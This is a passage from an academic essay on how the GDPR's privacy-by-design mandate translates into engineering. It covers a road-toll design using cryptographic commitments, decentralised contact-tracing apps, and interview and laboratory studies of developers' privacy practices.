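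One reason to start with data minimisation is that notices, consent and encryption don't limit how much data a company collects. To minimise data, engineers also have to define the service exactly, since they can't tell which data are necessary until they know what the system has to compute. The necessary data differ from one system to the next. Diaz described an electronic petition that hides who signed but reveals the votes, and a road toll that must identify drivers to bill them but can hide where they went.

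In slides for a later talk, Troncoso (2017) called data minimisation in privacy-preserving systems "a bad metaphor". In many of these designs the data still exist, but they stay on the user's device, reach the server encrypted, or are split across several servers. Engineers instead minimise the risk to users and the trust users have to place in other people.

Diaz also warned against turning such methods into checklists, which a company can complete to show compliance without reducing the risks. Engineers who want more precise requirements therefore share some of Waldman's worry about paperwork.

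### Methods for getting from a principle to a specification

Hoepman (2012), in *Privacy Design Strategies*, observed that engineers had plenty of privacy technology for the implementation stage but were "basically empty handed" at the start of a project. He used European data protection law to derive eight strategies that an architect could apply before choosing any technology. The examples in the right-hand column apply the strategies to a road toll.

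| Strategy | Instruction to the architect | Possible use in a road toll |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise | Process as little personal data as possible | Record nothing on roads that are free |
| Hide | Keep personal data and the links between them out of plain view | Encrypt the trips stored in the car |
| Separate | Process data in separate places | Compute each driver's fee inside the car |
| Aggregate | Use the least detail that is still useful | Send one total a month |
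| Inform | Tell people what happens to their data | Show the driver how the car arrived at the fee |
| Control | Give people a say in it | Let the driver delete old trips |
| Enforce | Adopt a lawful privacy policy and back it with technical controls | Block staff from opening billing records without a reason |
| Demonstrate | Be able to prove compliance | Log every request for a car's location |

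Hoepman then checked the strategies against the legal principles. No design can make an illegitimate purpose legitimate, and purpose limitation also needs organisational procedures. The only strategy he matched with the right to erasure was "enforce", which for backups would mean a retention policy and software to carry it out. He found many reusable designs for "minimise" and "hide" but knew of none for "separate" or "control", so engineers had far more help with keeping data secret than with giving people control over their data.

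Threat modelling starts from what could go wrong. LINDDUN, a threat-modelling method developed at KU Leuven, is named after seven kinds of threat: linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and non-compliance. Engineers draw a diagram of how data move through the system and check each part for these threats. They then rank the threats they find and choose measures against the serious ones. *‘Privacy by Design’ in EU Law* (Porcedda, 2018) cites LINDDUN as an attempt to embed legal requirements in software development.

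For a toll system, the engineers would ask whether the server can link two trips to the same car or infer where a driver lives. They would also consider non-repudiation, which means that a driver can't plausibly deny having been somewhere. LINDDUN lists this as a privacy threat, but a toll operator needs some of it to catch cheats. The engineers can identify this conflict with the method, but they have to resolve it themselves.

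Standards bodies have tried to help as well. ISO 31700-1, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2023, sets out 30 requirements for privacy by design in consumer goods and services. They cover the whole life of a product, but they are deliberately high-level and prescribe neither a design method nor a technology. A company could probably follow them and still build a toll that tracks every car. (European bodies drafting standards for human oversight of AI face a similar choice about how specific to be.)

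Few of the available methods have much evidence behind them. Wijesundara, Warren and Arachchilage (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed tools and guidelines meant to help developers with privacy. They searched digital libraries and found 7,428 publications, of which 22 met their criteria. One criterion was evidence from developers or software students who had used the proposed method. They concluded that most of the solutions were untested proofs of concept.

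### Two ways to charge for a road

Suppose a government wants to charge drivers by the kilometre, with higher prices on busy roads and at rush hour. In design A, a unit in the car uploads its position every 10 seconds, or 360 times per hour of driving, and a server works out the fee. Someone who drives 1,500 kilometres a month at an average of 80 kilometres an hour would send the operator 6,750 positions, enough to show where she lives, works and spends the night.

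Replacing her name with a code would do little to hide her identity. Troncoso cites a study of 1.5 million people in which four location points, recorded by the hour and to the nearest phone mast, singled out 95 per cent of them. Design A collects four points in under a minute, though points so close together reveal less than four spread over a day.

In her slides, Troncoso shows how an engineer could improve on this design. She lists the data the service uses: locations to compute the bill, the amount to charge, a name and address for sending the bill, and payment details. She then asks which of these have to leave the car. The locations don't, because the car can compute the fee itself. But the operator then has to trust a device the driver could tamper with.

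In design B, the car sends the total fee with cryptographic evidence that it added up the fee correctly. Balasch, Rial and colleagues built and tested such a system in *PrETP* (2010).

1. The car divides each trip into segments of one kilometre and looks up the price of each.
2. For each segment, it computes a scrambled fingerprint of the place and time, and a commitment to the price. A commitment is like a sealed envelope. The operator cannot see inside, and the driver cannot change the contents later.
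3. It attaches a proof that the price is on the operator's official list, without revealing which price it is.
4. At the end of the month it signs and sends the total, the fingerprints, the commitments and the proofs.
5. If a roadside camera has photographed the car, the operator asks it to open the envelope for that place and time. A driver who switched the unit off, or faked a cheaper route, has no matching envelope.

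The operator can check the total without seeing the individual prices. To commit to a price p, the car picks a random number r and computes c = g^p × h^r (mod n), where g, h and n are public numbers. Multiplying commitments adds their exponents, so if three kilometres cost 10, 10 and 4 cents, the product of their commitments is g^24 × h^(r₁+r₂+r₃) (mod n). The car reports the 24 cents and the sum of the random numbers, and the operator checks that putting them into the formula gives the same result as multiplying the three commitments.

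Without the proof in step 3, a driver could cancel the month's bill by committing to a huge negative price for one kilometre, and a random camera would almost certainly miss that kilometre. An honest driver who passes a camera reveals only the segment where the camera already saw her.

### What decides between the designs, and what the better one costs

Under data minimisation, B is the better choice if the purpose is only to charge each driver the right amount, because the server doesn't need the positions for that. If the operator also wants detailed traffic statistics, it can argue for collecting at least some of them, so the choice depends a lot on who defines the purpose.

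Article 25 does not clearly require one design over the other. Design A can include pseudonymisation, the article's example of a suitable measure. The operator could also encrypt the positions, restrict access and delete them after billing, and argue that it had done enough. The rule on defaults comes closer to requiring design B, since a regulator could reason that if B works, the positions are not necessary for billing. But the regulator would have to know about B, and the article does not specify how much extra engineering a controller must do to make data unnecessary.

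In *The trouble with Article 25 (and how to fix it)*, Rubinstein and Good (2020) trace this uncertainty to two traditions in engineering. Engineers in the hard privacy tradition try to avoid having to trust the organisation at all, usually by using cryptography, as in design B. Those in the soft privacy tradition accept that the organisation will hold the data and give people tools such as dashboards and consent settings, which an operator could add to design A. Parts of the GDPR support each tradition. Its data minimisation principle favours hard privacy, while many of the rights it gives individuals make sense only if somebody holds data about them.

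Rubinstein and Good also blame the drafting of Article 25. It overlaps confusingly with the GDPR's accountability rules, and it avoids naming engineering techniques in order to stay technologically neutral. They consider pseudonymisation a poor choice for its one example. Legislators removed some mechanisms that might later have clarified the article, and Rubinstein and Good think certification and codes of conduct are ill-suited to clarifying it. Bygrave had similarly complained that the article is unclear to the people who engineer systems.

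They mainly propose requiring controllers to use "mature" hard privacy technologies for data minimisation. They would also encourage the use of such technologies in public projects, issue guidance on design and favour rewards over penalties. The requirement would give engineers something much closer to a specification. It would also answer part of Bamberger and Mulligan's objection that specific rules go out of date, since regulators could update what counts as mature. But someone would have to decide which technologies are mature, and companies that prefer design A would have a strong incentive to call the alternatives immature.

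The road toll example shows how hard that judgement could be. Balasch and colleagues' prototype cost $500, which they expected to fall sharply in mass production. With the longest cryptographic keys they tested, its small processor could keep up with a car only up to about 57 kilometres an hour without a special chip, while shorter keys raised the limit to 124. The operator could check the payments of a million cars with about 36 ordinary computers, even with the longest keys. These requirements don't look prohibitive, especially on modern hardware, but design A avoids them entirely.

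B also transmits around ten times as much data as A. Its proofs take up roughly 2 megabytes a month for the driver above, whereas A's 6,750 points, at 32 bytes each, take up about 0.2 megabytes. Yet B is the design that minimises data in the legal sense, which is a fair illustration of Troncoso's complaint about the metaphor.

Less flexible prices may matter more to a transport ministry. The prototype had nine prices, for three types of road at three times of day, and each applied to a full kilometre. Either the contract had to specify which price counted when a driver left the motorway halfway through a kilometre, or the engineers had to use a different kind of proof. Under B, the operator also still learns the total fee and the distance, and might use them to guess at routes. Cars could send dummy segments priced at zero to make this harder, but that would require more computing and data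 transmission.

*VPriv*, by Popa, Balakrishnan and Blumberg, describes another private design besides B. Cars upload their positions under random tags, and cryptography lets the server verify each driver's total without learning which tags belong to that driver. They estimated that 30 processor cores could handle a million cars. Balasch and colleagues objected that an operator could use tracking software to link the anonymous points. Minimisation therefore rules out A fairly easily, but choosing between the alternatives requires analysing who might attack the system and how.

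Translating a principle well at the start may not be enough, because of how companies build software. Kostova, Gürses and Troncoso (2020) illustrate this with private billing in *Privacy Engineering Meets Software Engineering*. A company might rent its customer database from one supplier and its fee calculation from another, and each would update its software on its own schedule, whereas researchers usually assume that one team controls the whole system and that its specification stays fixed. Calls to these services can reveal information such as the number of customers, even if each service protects the data it holds. Engineers would have to repeat the privacy analysis as the services changed.

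### How contact-tracing apps became decentralised

The COVID-19 pandemic forced governments to make a similar choice in a few weeks. In the spring of 2020, many wanted apps that would warn people who had been near someone infected. Phones would broadcast changing codes over Bluetooth and store the codes they received from nearby phones.

In the centralised design, a user who tested positive uploaded the codes her phone had received, and a server used them to identify whom to warn. The server's operator could learn who had been near her and, as more people reported infections, piece together part of a population's social network. In the decentralised design, her phone uploaded only information about the codes it had sent, and every other phone downloaded this and checked for matches itself. The engineers had turned privacy into a requirement that anyone could test, which was that the server's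 operator must not be able to learn who met whom.

A European group led by Troncoso published DP-3T, a decentralised protocol, in early April 2020, with Gürses among its many co-authors. On 10 April Apple and Google announced a similar joint system, and later that month hundreds of academics signed an open letter warning against centralised designs. Germany, which had been leaning towards a centralised app, switched to a decentralised one on 26 April.

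Supporters of centralised apps reasonably argued that a central server made it easier for health authorities to see how the virus was spreading, adjust the criteria for a warning and detect false reports. The law did not rule out centralised apps either. In guidelines from April 2020, the EDPB treated both centralised and decentralised designs as viable with adequate safeguards, though it had said that the decentralised one fitted data minimisation better.

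Apple and Google had the power to decide whether contact-tracing apps would be centralised or decentralised in most countries. iPhones restricted how apps could use Bluetooth in the background, and the companies offered a way around this only to apps that used their decentralised system. Britain tried a centralised app on the Isle of Wight and abandoned it in June 2020. In tests, the app had detected about 75 per cent of nearby Android phones but only 4 per cent of iPhones. France asked Apple to relax the restriction, without success, and launched a centralised app anyway.

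Norway offers the strongest evidence that the law influenced design. Its first contact-tracing app stored both location and Bluetooth data centrally. In June 2020 the Norwegian data protection authority moved to ban the processing as disproportionate, and the public health institute suspended the app and deleted the data. Norway later adopted the Apple and Google system.

Translating the principles into a working protocol clearly mattered, because without one the companies and governments would have had no alternative to the centralised apps. But DP-3T probably would not have displaced those apps by itself. The firms that controlled the phones adopted the same approach, although no elected body had given them that role.

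### Does translation narrow the value?

Critics reply that engineers translate only the part of privacy that they know how to specify. Pohle (2019), in *Privacy and Data Protection by Design*, compares talking about privacy by design to talking about "democracy by design" without specifying whether the democracy is direct or representative. People disagree about what privacy is, so anyone who writes a specification chooses one view of it.

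The technical requirement chosen is usually confidentiality. Veale, Binns and Ausloos, in *When data protection by design and data subject rights clash* (2018), describe a trial in which Transport for London recorded more than 500 million Wi-Fi connection requests at 54 stations over four weeks in 2016. Transport for London scrambled the phones' identifiers to protect passengers, but still refused to release the data under freedom of information law because someone who matched them with other data might identify individuals. The scrambling also makes it hard to find one person's records if she asks to see or erase them. Veale and colleagues argue that measures like this can leave people exposed to a capable attacker while taking away their means of managing the risk.

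They don't accuse the organisations of doing this deliberately. Their remedies include separate systems for honouring people's rights and impact assessments that spell out the trade-off. This seems right, and suggests that the loss is avoidable. In design B the detailed trips stay in the car, so an engineer could let the driver inspect and delete them without the operator having to find her in a database.

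Murphy and Shrishak (2026), in *Protecting the 'Privacy' in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, make a broader objection about power. Apple planned to detect images of child abuse by comparing fingerprints of users' photos with a database, partly on the phone. Murphy and Shrishak accept that the system met its own privacy specification, but the specification didn't account for a government that might use the system to search for political material. Apple abandoned the plan after widespread criticism.

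Their other case is Google's Topics, which let advertisers target people by broad interests inferred from their browsing. It reduced the need for third-party cookies but kept the profiling, and Google has since retired it. Murphy and Shrishak call the branding "privacy washing". They add that only a few large companies have the resources and infrastructure to deploy such technologies at scale, so relying on these technologies can entrench those companies. The contact-tracing apps fit this pattern closely, even though the result was good for privacy.

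Design B has the same weakness. The operator has to be able to update the car's software, and a future government could order an update that sends the locations after all. Cryptography therefore protects drivers only if the people who can change the design leave it in place.

This is a serious objection to treating a specification as the whole value, but principles still have to be translated into requirements. Waldman's interviewees had narrowed privacy to notices or encryption without any formal method, and mostly without noticing. An engineer who writes down that the server must not be able to determine a car's route has narrowed it too, but a driver, a lawyer or a regulator can read that sentence and point out what is missing.

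The three views differ on four points that evidence can address. Waldman expects developers to do little with a mandate even when they know about it, Bamberger and Mulligan expect them to act if privacy staff work beside them, and the engineers expect them to act once they have requirements they can build and test. On enforcement, Waldman expects regulators to accept documents, Bamberger and Mulligan think active regulators can change what companies do, and Rubinstein and Good doubt that regulators can enforce a design duty well until it refers to actual engineering techniques. On whether running systems have changed, Waldman's view is hardly at all, Bamberger and Mulligan's is mainly at companies under outside pressure, and the engineers' is mainly where someone had a workable design ready. The fourth point is what caused the changes that did occur, which could be the law, its enforcement,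 publicity, a usable specification or, as with the contact-tracing apps, a company that controlled the platform.

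## What developers and privacy engineers say about their work

The three views disagree about whether developers act on a mandate once they know of it. Researchers have repeatedly asked developers about this since the GDPR took effect. The interviewees mostly describe vague guidance, late legal advice and little checking, much as Waldman's did before the GDPR. But some also describe things they built or bought because of the law. Those cases are the most useful evidence here because they concern the product.

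Hadar and colleagues interviewed 27 practitioners in 2013 and 2014, before the GDPR. These developers tended to confuse privacy with data security and thought mainly of outside attackers. In another early study, Bednar and colleagues interviewed six senior engineers, who saw privacy as the legal world's responsibility and found dealing with that world frustrating.

### What developers know

Developers seem to know more privacy techniques than they used to. In interviews for *Privacy Engineering in the Wild*, Iwaya, Babar and Rashid (2022) asked 30 software practitioners in nine countries about the ten privacy strategies that Hadar and colleagues had listed. On average, the practitioners knew eight and had used five or six. Compared with the earlier sample, more of them had anonymised data or let users delete it. Encryption was still the most common measure.

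Some of this progress is only a change in terminology. Sixteen of the 30 interviewees said they anonymised data, but eight had replaced names with user IDs and the other eight had just removed identifiers. One software engineer pointed out that a user ID was all he needed to target someone with advertisements. The comparison with Hadar's group is also rough, because neither sample was random. Twenty-one of Iwaya's interviewees lived in Sri Lanka, Brazil or Australia, and only three lived in countries where the GDPR applies directly, though their companies often had clients abroad.

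They knew less about the law. Nineteen said they were familiar with privacy laws, but only seven could, for example, list the principles or compare two statutes. Hardly any used the methods privacy engineers have developed for turning principles into requirements. Sixteen used no such method or tool, and only one used Hoepman's design strategies. In a 2020 Brazilian survey, *Perceptions of ICT Practitioners Regarding Software Privacy*, most respondents expected the country's new data protection law to change how software teams work, but said they lacked the knowledge to implement it.

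The confusion of privacy with security has also persisted. *Those things are written by lawyers, and programmers are reading that* (Horstmann, Domiks and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with ten developers, ten privacy experts and ten team coordinators, such as product owners and project managers, recruited in 16 countries through the freelancing platform Upwork in late 2022. When asked about privacy, eight of the coordinators talked about encryption and authentication. Partway through the study, the interviewers began explaining the difference between privacy and security, but this did not noticeably change the answers. Seven of the developers also lacked solid knowledge of the rules they had to implement.

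Developers may also think they don't need to know the law because somebody else has dealt with it. For *Privacy in ERP Systems*, Pang, Labunets and Gadyatskaya (2026) interviewed seven developers and nine consultants and managers at one consultancy in the Netherlands. They set up and adapt enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, which hold a company's accounts and its records on staff, suppliers and customers. Some of the interviewees had never heard of privacy by design. One manager said, "The ERP system is already compliant," and another said that Microsoft supplied a privacy certificate with it.

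This is partly reasonable, since a vendor can build deletion rules once and spare hundreds of customers the work. But a vendor can't know which data a particular customer needs, and Article 25 requires the controller to limit processing to its own purposes. One developer at the consultancy always asked customers for a test file but in practice received real payroll data, which no certificate prevents.

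### Who is supposed to act

Many of the practitioners Iwaya and colleagues interviewed accepted some responsibility for privacy, unlike the senior engineers in the earlier study. Thirteen said it belonged to the whole organisation, 12 said the system's architect had more of it than others, and eight felt a personal duty. Twenty-four had started a discussion about privacy at work. Only two said they had noticed problems but lacked the power to act on them.

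Interface designers give a gloomier account. In *We Wanted to Do Better Than the Law*, Yao, Cheng and Guo (2026) interviewed 12 designers in seven countries who had all considered privacy in their designs. One at a German online shop said they could make suggestions, but "if it's turned down, it's turned down." A freelancer said the client decides what data to collect once the design is handed over. Others could design a form that asked for less data, but couldn't control what developers did with it.

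These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Iwaya's figures mostly concern raising privacy issues, which is much easier than winning the argument about them. Also, about a third of Iwaya's interviewees worked alone or in start-ups, where one person's design decision can affect the whole product, whereas Yao's designers often had to persuade managers, clients and developers in turn.

Other interviewees placed the responsibility elsewhere. A consultant in the ERP study said clients were responsible for what they put into the system. Half of the privacy experts in the Upwork interviews left it to developers to implement requirements properly, while seven of the ten developers said they had no control over advertising. Under Article 25, the consultant is largely right, since the client is normally the controller, but the client may rely on the consultancy, which relies on Microsoft.

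### When the lawyers arrive

Late legal advice defeats much of the purpose of a by-design duty. Nine of the ten privacy experts in the Upwork interviews said they usually joined a project at the beginning. Five had also joined some projects only when asked, and four had been called in after the product was running. Among the developers, six said privacy work started at the beginning and three said it usually started in the testing phase. The experts' answers probably make early involvement look more common than it is, because experts don't hear about the projects on which nobody consults an expert.

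Checking whether the finished system meets the requirements is rarer still. Eight of the ten experts relied on other employees to tell them whether the team had met the requirements, and five said they lacked the technical skill to check. One expert said of the requirements, "It's normally just sent out and then that's it." A developer who had worked for large organisations had never seen anyone properly assess a finished system against its privacy requirements. But four experts mentioned regular audits, and a few coordinators and developers tested access rules themselves by creating dummy accounts with different permissions.

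Specialist privacy engineers describe much closer involvement. Samarin, Narla and colleagues interviewed 27 of them in the United States between late 2023 and late 2024 for *Defining Privacy Engineering as a Profession* (2025). Nearly all reviewed products or features and advised the teams building them, and one described going back to check that a team had reduced the risks. Money probably explains much of the difference. Half of these engineers worked for organisations with at least 100,000 employees, which can afford someone who understands both the law and the code. In the Upwork interviews, a legal adviser said clients with limited budgets found long discussions with privacy professionals expensive.

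### The people in between

Horstmann and colleagues also showed their interviewees typical privacy requirements and asked how they would handle them. One requirement was to enable access control for a database. Six of the coordinators couldn't tell what to build, and seven of the developers wanted a clearer definition. They needed to know who should have access, to which parts of the data, and what each person could do with them. These answers support the engineers' case for precise requirements.

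Another requirement set a maximum time for keeping data. Most of the developers could describe a solution, such as a script that deletes records when the period ends. One coordinator, a chief executive, noticed without a regulator's help that a form he had deleted would still be in the company's backup and would come "back into life" when somebody restored the backup. He added that the company would need a mechanism to handle this and would have to check it.

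Developers and privacy experts seldom work out such details together. Of the 20 experts and developers, 19 said they often communicated through a team lead, product owner or other manager. Most commonly, an outside expert wrote the requirements and was then unavailable for questions. One product owner said a legal question of ten words often had to be broken down into five or six simpler ones. Most of these intermediaries had a software background, so they were interpreting legal language they didn't understand well themselves.

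Klymenko and colleagues interviewed 16 privacy professionals and identified a role they call "Go-Betweens", people who know both the technical and the legal side (cited in Ayalon, Toch and colleagues, 2026, *From Regulation to Engineering*). Without them, lawyers and developers did not share an understanding of the "technical measures" that Article 25 requires.

Privacy engineers are the most specialised version of this role. The ones Samarin and colleagues interviewed spent much of their time interpreting laws, negotiating with legal teams and explaining the result to product teams. Those in legal departments could easily invoke the law but struggled to get technical changes made. Those in engineering could influence the design but had more trouble getting lawyers to approve it.

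This fits Bamberger and Mulligan's claim that privacy staff are more effective when they work close to product teams, although it suggests that moving them there has a drawback. A survey by Prybylo and colleagues, which Ayalon and colleagues cite, is harder to reconcile with the optimists' view. It covered 362 members of software teams in 23 countries and found that having a chief privacy officer was associated with greater confidence in a company's privacy measures, but not with better privacy outcomes. Waldman would probably have predicted this. Bamberger and Mulligan could reply that a chief privacy officer achieves little without trained staff in the business units.

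### What people are rewarded for

Eight of the ten experts in the Upwork interviews named fear of fines as a main reason for getting privacy right. Six of the ten developers said companies didn't treat privacy as a priority. Both can be true of the same company, because the legal department worries about fines while developers have release dates to meet. At the Dutch consultancy, one developer said a colleague who ignored the GDPR might lose their job, and another said the GDPR would be the lowest priority.

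Privacy engineers face a similar problem, even though privacy is their job. Nearly all of those in the American interviews said their employers evaluated them informally. Some counted the absence of incidents as success, but it is hard to prove that a privacy engineer prevented an incident. Several said their companies paid attention to privacy only after an incident or a regulator's inquiry. One thought companies took security more seriously than privacy because security failures had worse consequences, including possible prison for the executive in charge.

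Interviewees disagree about how much of the pressure comes from the law. Twenty-three of Iwaya's 30 practitioners named compliance with regulations and standards as a primary concern, while only two or three mentioned pressure from customers or users. Zhang, Ebbers and Martin (2024) interviewed nine experts from seven companies for *Implementing GDPR*, six years after the GDPR took effect. They found that companies had become more cautious with data, and attributed this to market and user demands as well as to strict regulation. If customers would have demanded the same caution anyway, less of the change is due to the mandate. But customers may have learned what to ask for because of the law, and it is hard to tell from interviews which is the case.

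### Whether companies collect less data

Zhang and colleagues also found that the volume of data companies collect had not gone down. This seems to contradict the survey by Ayalon and colleagues, who questioned 156 American developers between March and June 2020. Fifty-five per cent agreed that they had been collecting less personal information since the GDPR, but 43 per cent said they occasionally or often collected as much personal data as possible in case they needed it later.

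Zhang's nine experts spoke four years later, and companies may have cut back on data collection in 2018 and then resumed it. Some of the American developers may also have agreed out of politeness, since majorities agreed with every statement about the GDPR in the survey, though the statement about collecting less data drew the least agreement. Neither team measured how much data was collected, so measurements of actual products should count for far more than either result.

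Ayalon and colleagues also used a statistical model to examine how the GDPR might affect what developers do. Developers who considered the GDPR more important reported using more privacy practices, and this was the strongest link in the model (standardised coefficient 0.695). If the other factors stayed the same, a developer who scored one standard deviation higher on the GDPR's importance would be expected to score about 0.7 standard deviations higher on privacy practices.

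Considering the GDPR important was also indirectly linked to privacy practices. Developers who considered it important tended to work in organisations that seemed to take privacy seriously (0.456), developers in such organisations had more favourable attitudes to privacy (0.414), and those with such attitudes reported more privacy practices (0.353). The indirect link, the product of these three coefficients, is about 0.067, roughly a tenth of the direct link.

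The direct link is weaker evidence than it appears, because the survey measured the GDPR's importance by asking developers what had changed since the regulation, including whether they discussed privacy more at work and collected less data. Those answers partly describe practice, so it isn't surprising that they correlate with other reports of good practice. The researchers also left the question about collecting as much data as possible out of the model, because it described behaviour that harms privacy. The choice is statistically defensible, but it excluded the behaviour that data minimisation most clearly forbids.

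In the survey by Prybylo and colleagues, organisational culture shaped privacy practices more than the rules of the region where a developer worked. This doesn't show that the GDPR has no effect, because American companies with European customers also have to follow it. In Ayalon's sample, 29 per cent of the developers worked for organisations that operated in Europe. If the GDPR changed practice everywhere, a comparison of regions would not reveal its effect.

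### Decisions that interviewees trace to the law

A few interviewees link a particular change, or an attempt at one, to legal requirements.

| What happened | Who reported it | How far the law explains it |
|---|---|---|
| The team sorted ERP users into roles so that nobody saw more than they needed | A developer at the Dutch consultancy (Pang and colleagues) | The developer said nobody would have bothered without the GDPR |
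| Developers added functions to ERP systems | Developers at the same consultancy | They did so to make the systems comply with the GDPR |
| The company bought systems only from EU firms | A product owner (Horstmann and colleagues) | The company did not allow data to leave the EU, which is stricter than the GDPR |
| A company stopped other innovation for about six months to comply | A head of product in Brazil (Iwaya and colleagues) | She blamed compliance, but named no particular design |
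| An online shop did only the minimum on its cookie banner | A designer in Germany (Yao and colleagues) | The law required something, and management refused to do more |
| A designer objected to emails without an unsubscribe option | A designer and product manager in India (Yao and colleagues) | The objection came after the designer learned that companies could be sued |

The ERP roles case is the most convincing because the developer says what would have happened otherwise. It also concerns a fairly concrete duty, since Article 25(2) limits who can access personal data by default. The purchasing rule shows that a law can change a technical decision even when a company goes further than the law requires. The GDPR restricts transfers of data outside the EU but allows them with suitable safeguards. The product owner complained that European suppliers didn't offer everything American ones did.

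None of these interviewees cites Article 25. Some of the cases clearly involve other rules, such as those on data transfers, cookies and marketing emails. The interviews are therefore better evidence that privacy law affects design than that the by-design mandate does.

Interviews also show that some decisions that look like compliance were made for other reasons. A developer at the Dutch consultancy minimised data "Not because of privacy but more because of the database size." Iwaya and colleagues likewise found that companies usually deleted data to save on storage. An auditor who saw only the systems might attribute both practices to the law. Conversely, a designer in the Netherlands described a team that carried out privacy impact assessments and went beyond the regulations a few years before the GDPR applied. Those designers did not need the mandate to do this, although the team's legal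 staff had encouraged them.

### How far to trust these accounts

People who agree to an interview about privacy probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Horstmann and colleagues mentioned privacy in their advertisement, and 15 of the 31 developers they invited declined or didn't reply, compared with 2 of the 12 privacy experts. Yao and colleagues looked for designers who advocated privacy, and found five of the 12 through articles or blog posts the designers had written about it. Pang and colleagues interviewed volunteers at a single company.

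This bias makes some of the findings more believable. If developers who volunteer to talk about privacy can't explain the law, their colleagues probably can't either. But the share of practitioners who raise privacy issues at work, 24 of 30 in Iwaya's study, is probably higher than in the profession as a whole. The bias could also exaggerate conflict with managers, who have nothing to refuse when a designer doesn't ask for more privacy.

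Ayalon and colleagues avoided part of this problem by not mentioning privacy when they recruited people. But their survey, like all the interviews, still depended on what developers said they did. Few people will tell a stranger that their company breaks the law, even anonymously, and many of Iwaya's interviewees had signed confidentiality agreements. Others may believe they have done something they haven't, like the practitioners who called a list of user IDs anonymous. Similarly, in the programming experiment, more developers knew that backups needed attention than had dealt with them.

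People also tend to explain their decisions with reasons that make sense in hindsight. A developer who remembers restricting access because of the GDPR may have done it because a customer insisted, and that customer may have been worried about the GDPR or about a disgruntled employee. A specific account of what the team would have built without the law therefore deserves more weight than a general statement that the law raised awareness.

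### A study that could settle the question

A field experiment might settle whether developers act on the mandate, which more interviews of the same kind would not. Several companies could randomly assign product teams about to build something that uses personal data, such as a backup system, to one of four groups. The first group would follow the company's usual process. The second would also get a short explanation of Article 25. The third would get a testable requirement, such as that no erased account may reappear after a restore. A privacy engineer would join each team in the fourth.

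Some months later, testers who didn't know which group each team was in would restore a backup and search it for accounts that the company had supposedly erased. For less clear-cut requirements, the testers could adapt a method from *I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws* (2025), in which researchers and a legal scholar matched the privacy issues in an invented fitness app to measures that could resolve them.

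If knowing about the mandate is enough, the second group should build better systems than the first. The third group should do best if the engineers are right, and the fourth if Bamberger and Mulligan are. If Waldman is right, the groups' backups should differ little. The researchers would also have to read the teams' specifications and messages, because a team might fix its backups for a reason unrelated to the experiment.

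Such a study would be hard to arrange. Teams talk to each other, so researchers might have to assign whole departments, and the participating companies would again be volunteers. The companies would also have to fix whatever the testers found, since a supervisory authority is unlikely to accept an experiment as an excuse for keeping data that should have been erased.

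## What developers build when a task has privacy consequences

Horstmann and colleagues have already run a smaller experiment of this kind in a laboratory. They used three tasks, including the account deletion described earlier, to test what professional developers do about privacy with no reminder, with a reminder, and with an expert on hand. They then read the code, so their results don't depend on what developers say they do.

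### Three groups and three tasks

The 30 developers worked on a prototype health app that lets patients book appointments and share medical records with doctors. They had up to five hours and took just under three and a half on average. Horstmann and colleagues randomly assigned them to three groups of ten. The first group's instructions did not mention privacy. The second group's instructions included a request, at the beginning and again at the end, for solutions that complied with privacy regulations. The third group got the same request and a chat window to a privacy expert, who was a certified data protection officer.

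The deletion task required developers to clear the backups too. In the search task, developers had to finish a function that lets doctors look up how patients with a given disease had been treated. Without a filter, any doctor could read the records of every patient in the system. To comply, developers could limit the results to the doctor's own patients, limit them to patients who had given permission, or leave out anything that could identify a person.

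The last task was to let an administrator email advertisements to all the app's users. Users had given their email addresses so they could deal with doctors, so a compliant version had to check that they had consented to advertising.

| Group | Fully compliant | Partly compliant | Working solutions, including the backup repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of privacy | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 28 of 40 |
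| Told to comply | 3 of 29 | 3 of 29 | 28 of 38 |
| Told to comply, with an expert on chat | 7 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 30 of 40 |

The middle group's totals are smaller because the researchers left out a few solutions that did not follow the task. A typical partial solution removed the user from one backup but not the others.

Of the 90 attempts, 79 did not fully comply. This figure somewhat overstates how often developers shipped something harmful, because it includes features they never finished. Across the three privacy tasks, developers delivered the requested feature 58 times. The groups produced similar numbers of working solutions, so attention to privacy doesn't seem to have reduced functionality much.

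### Knowing and doing

The study found a larger gap between what developers said and what they did than the one over backups. In the interviews, 28 of the 30 said that doctors should not simply be able to see every patient's data, but only six had fully prevented it. Twenty-two named consent as the way to make the advertising task compliant, but only two had built a consent check, and neither got the emails to work. The 13 developers who completed the advertising function all wrote code that would have emailed people who had never agreed to it.

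Some of this may be hindsight, since the interviewers asked about the privacy issues in each task. But several developers noticed a problem while coding. One stopped halfway through the advertising function, shocked at what they were building. Another suspected that users should subscribe first, but reasoned, "okay, you want it, and then you get it." A third had doubts about a ready-made function that fetched all users, but used it anyway out of what they called laziness.

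Ten developers pointed to code already in the app and said it wasn't their job to fix it. Fourteen mentioned trouble with the technology, and four of these ran short of time and put functionality first. When asked about privacy, twenty-two talked about security, mostly encryption.

Existing code could also help. The search task produced six of the 11 fully compliant solutions. The app already had a system through which patients gave doctors access to their records, and five developers reused it. The deletion task required developers to edit old backups, and the advertising task required them to build a consent system from scratch. This fits the engineers' view that people protect privacy when a workable design is ready. But the tasks differed in other ways too, and the researchers did not set out to vary how much existing code developers could reuse.

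### The expert on chat

Only four of the ten developers with access to the expert asked for help, mostly to confirm a solution they already had in mind. The developer who sent the most messages apologised for "bugging you so much lately". Two others held back because they were afraid of asking too much or didn't know what to ask.

Five of the group's seven fully compliant solutions came from developers who had contacted the expert. The six developers who never did produced the other two in 18 attempts, about the same rate as the group that was told to comply but had no expert. Having an expert available therefore seems to have made little difference to people who didn't use the chat. It is harder to say how much the expert helped those who did, because more careful developers may be more likely to ask, and one who checked whether the backups had to be cleaned thought the answer was "kind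 of obvious".

This is not a fair test of Bamberger and Mulligan's view, because the privacy staff they describe went looking for problems. An expert who waits for messages is more like the lawyers Waldman interviewed.

Developers' confidence was a poor predictor of whether their code complied. On a five-point scale, those told to comply rated their confidence 2.3 on average, compared with 1.5 in the control group. The only extremely confident developer had no compliant solutions. This is worrying for the privacy experts who rely on other employees to tell them whether a team has met the requirements.

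### How much the experiment can support

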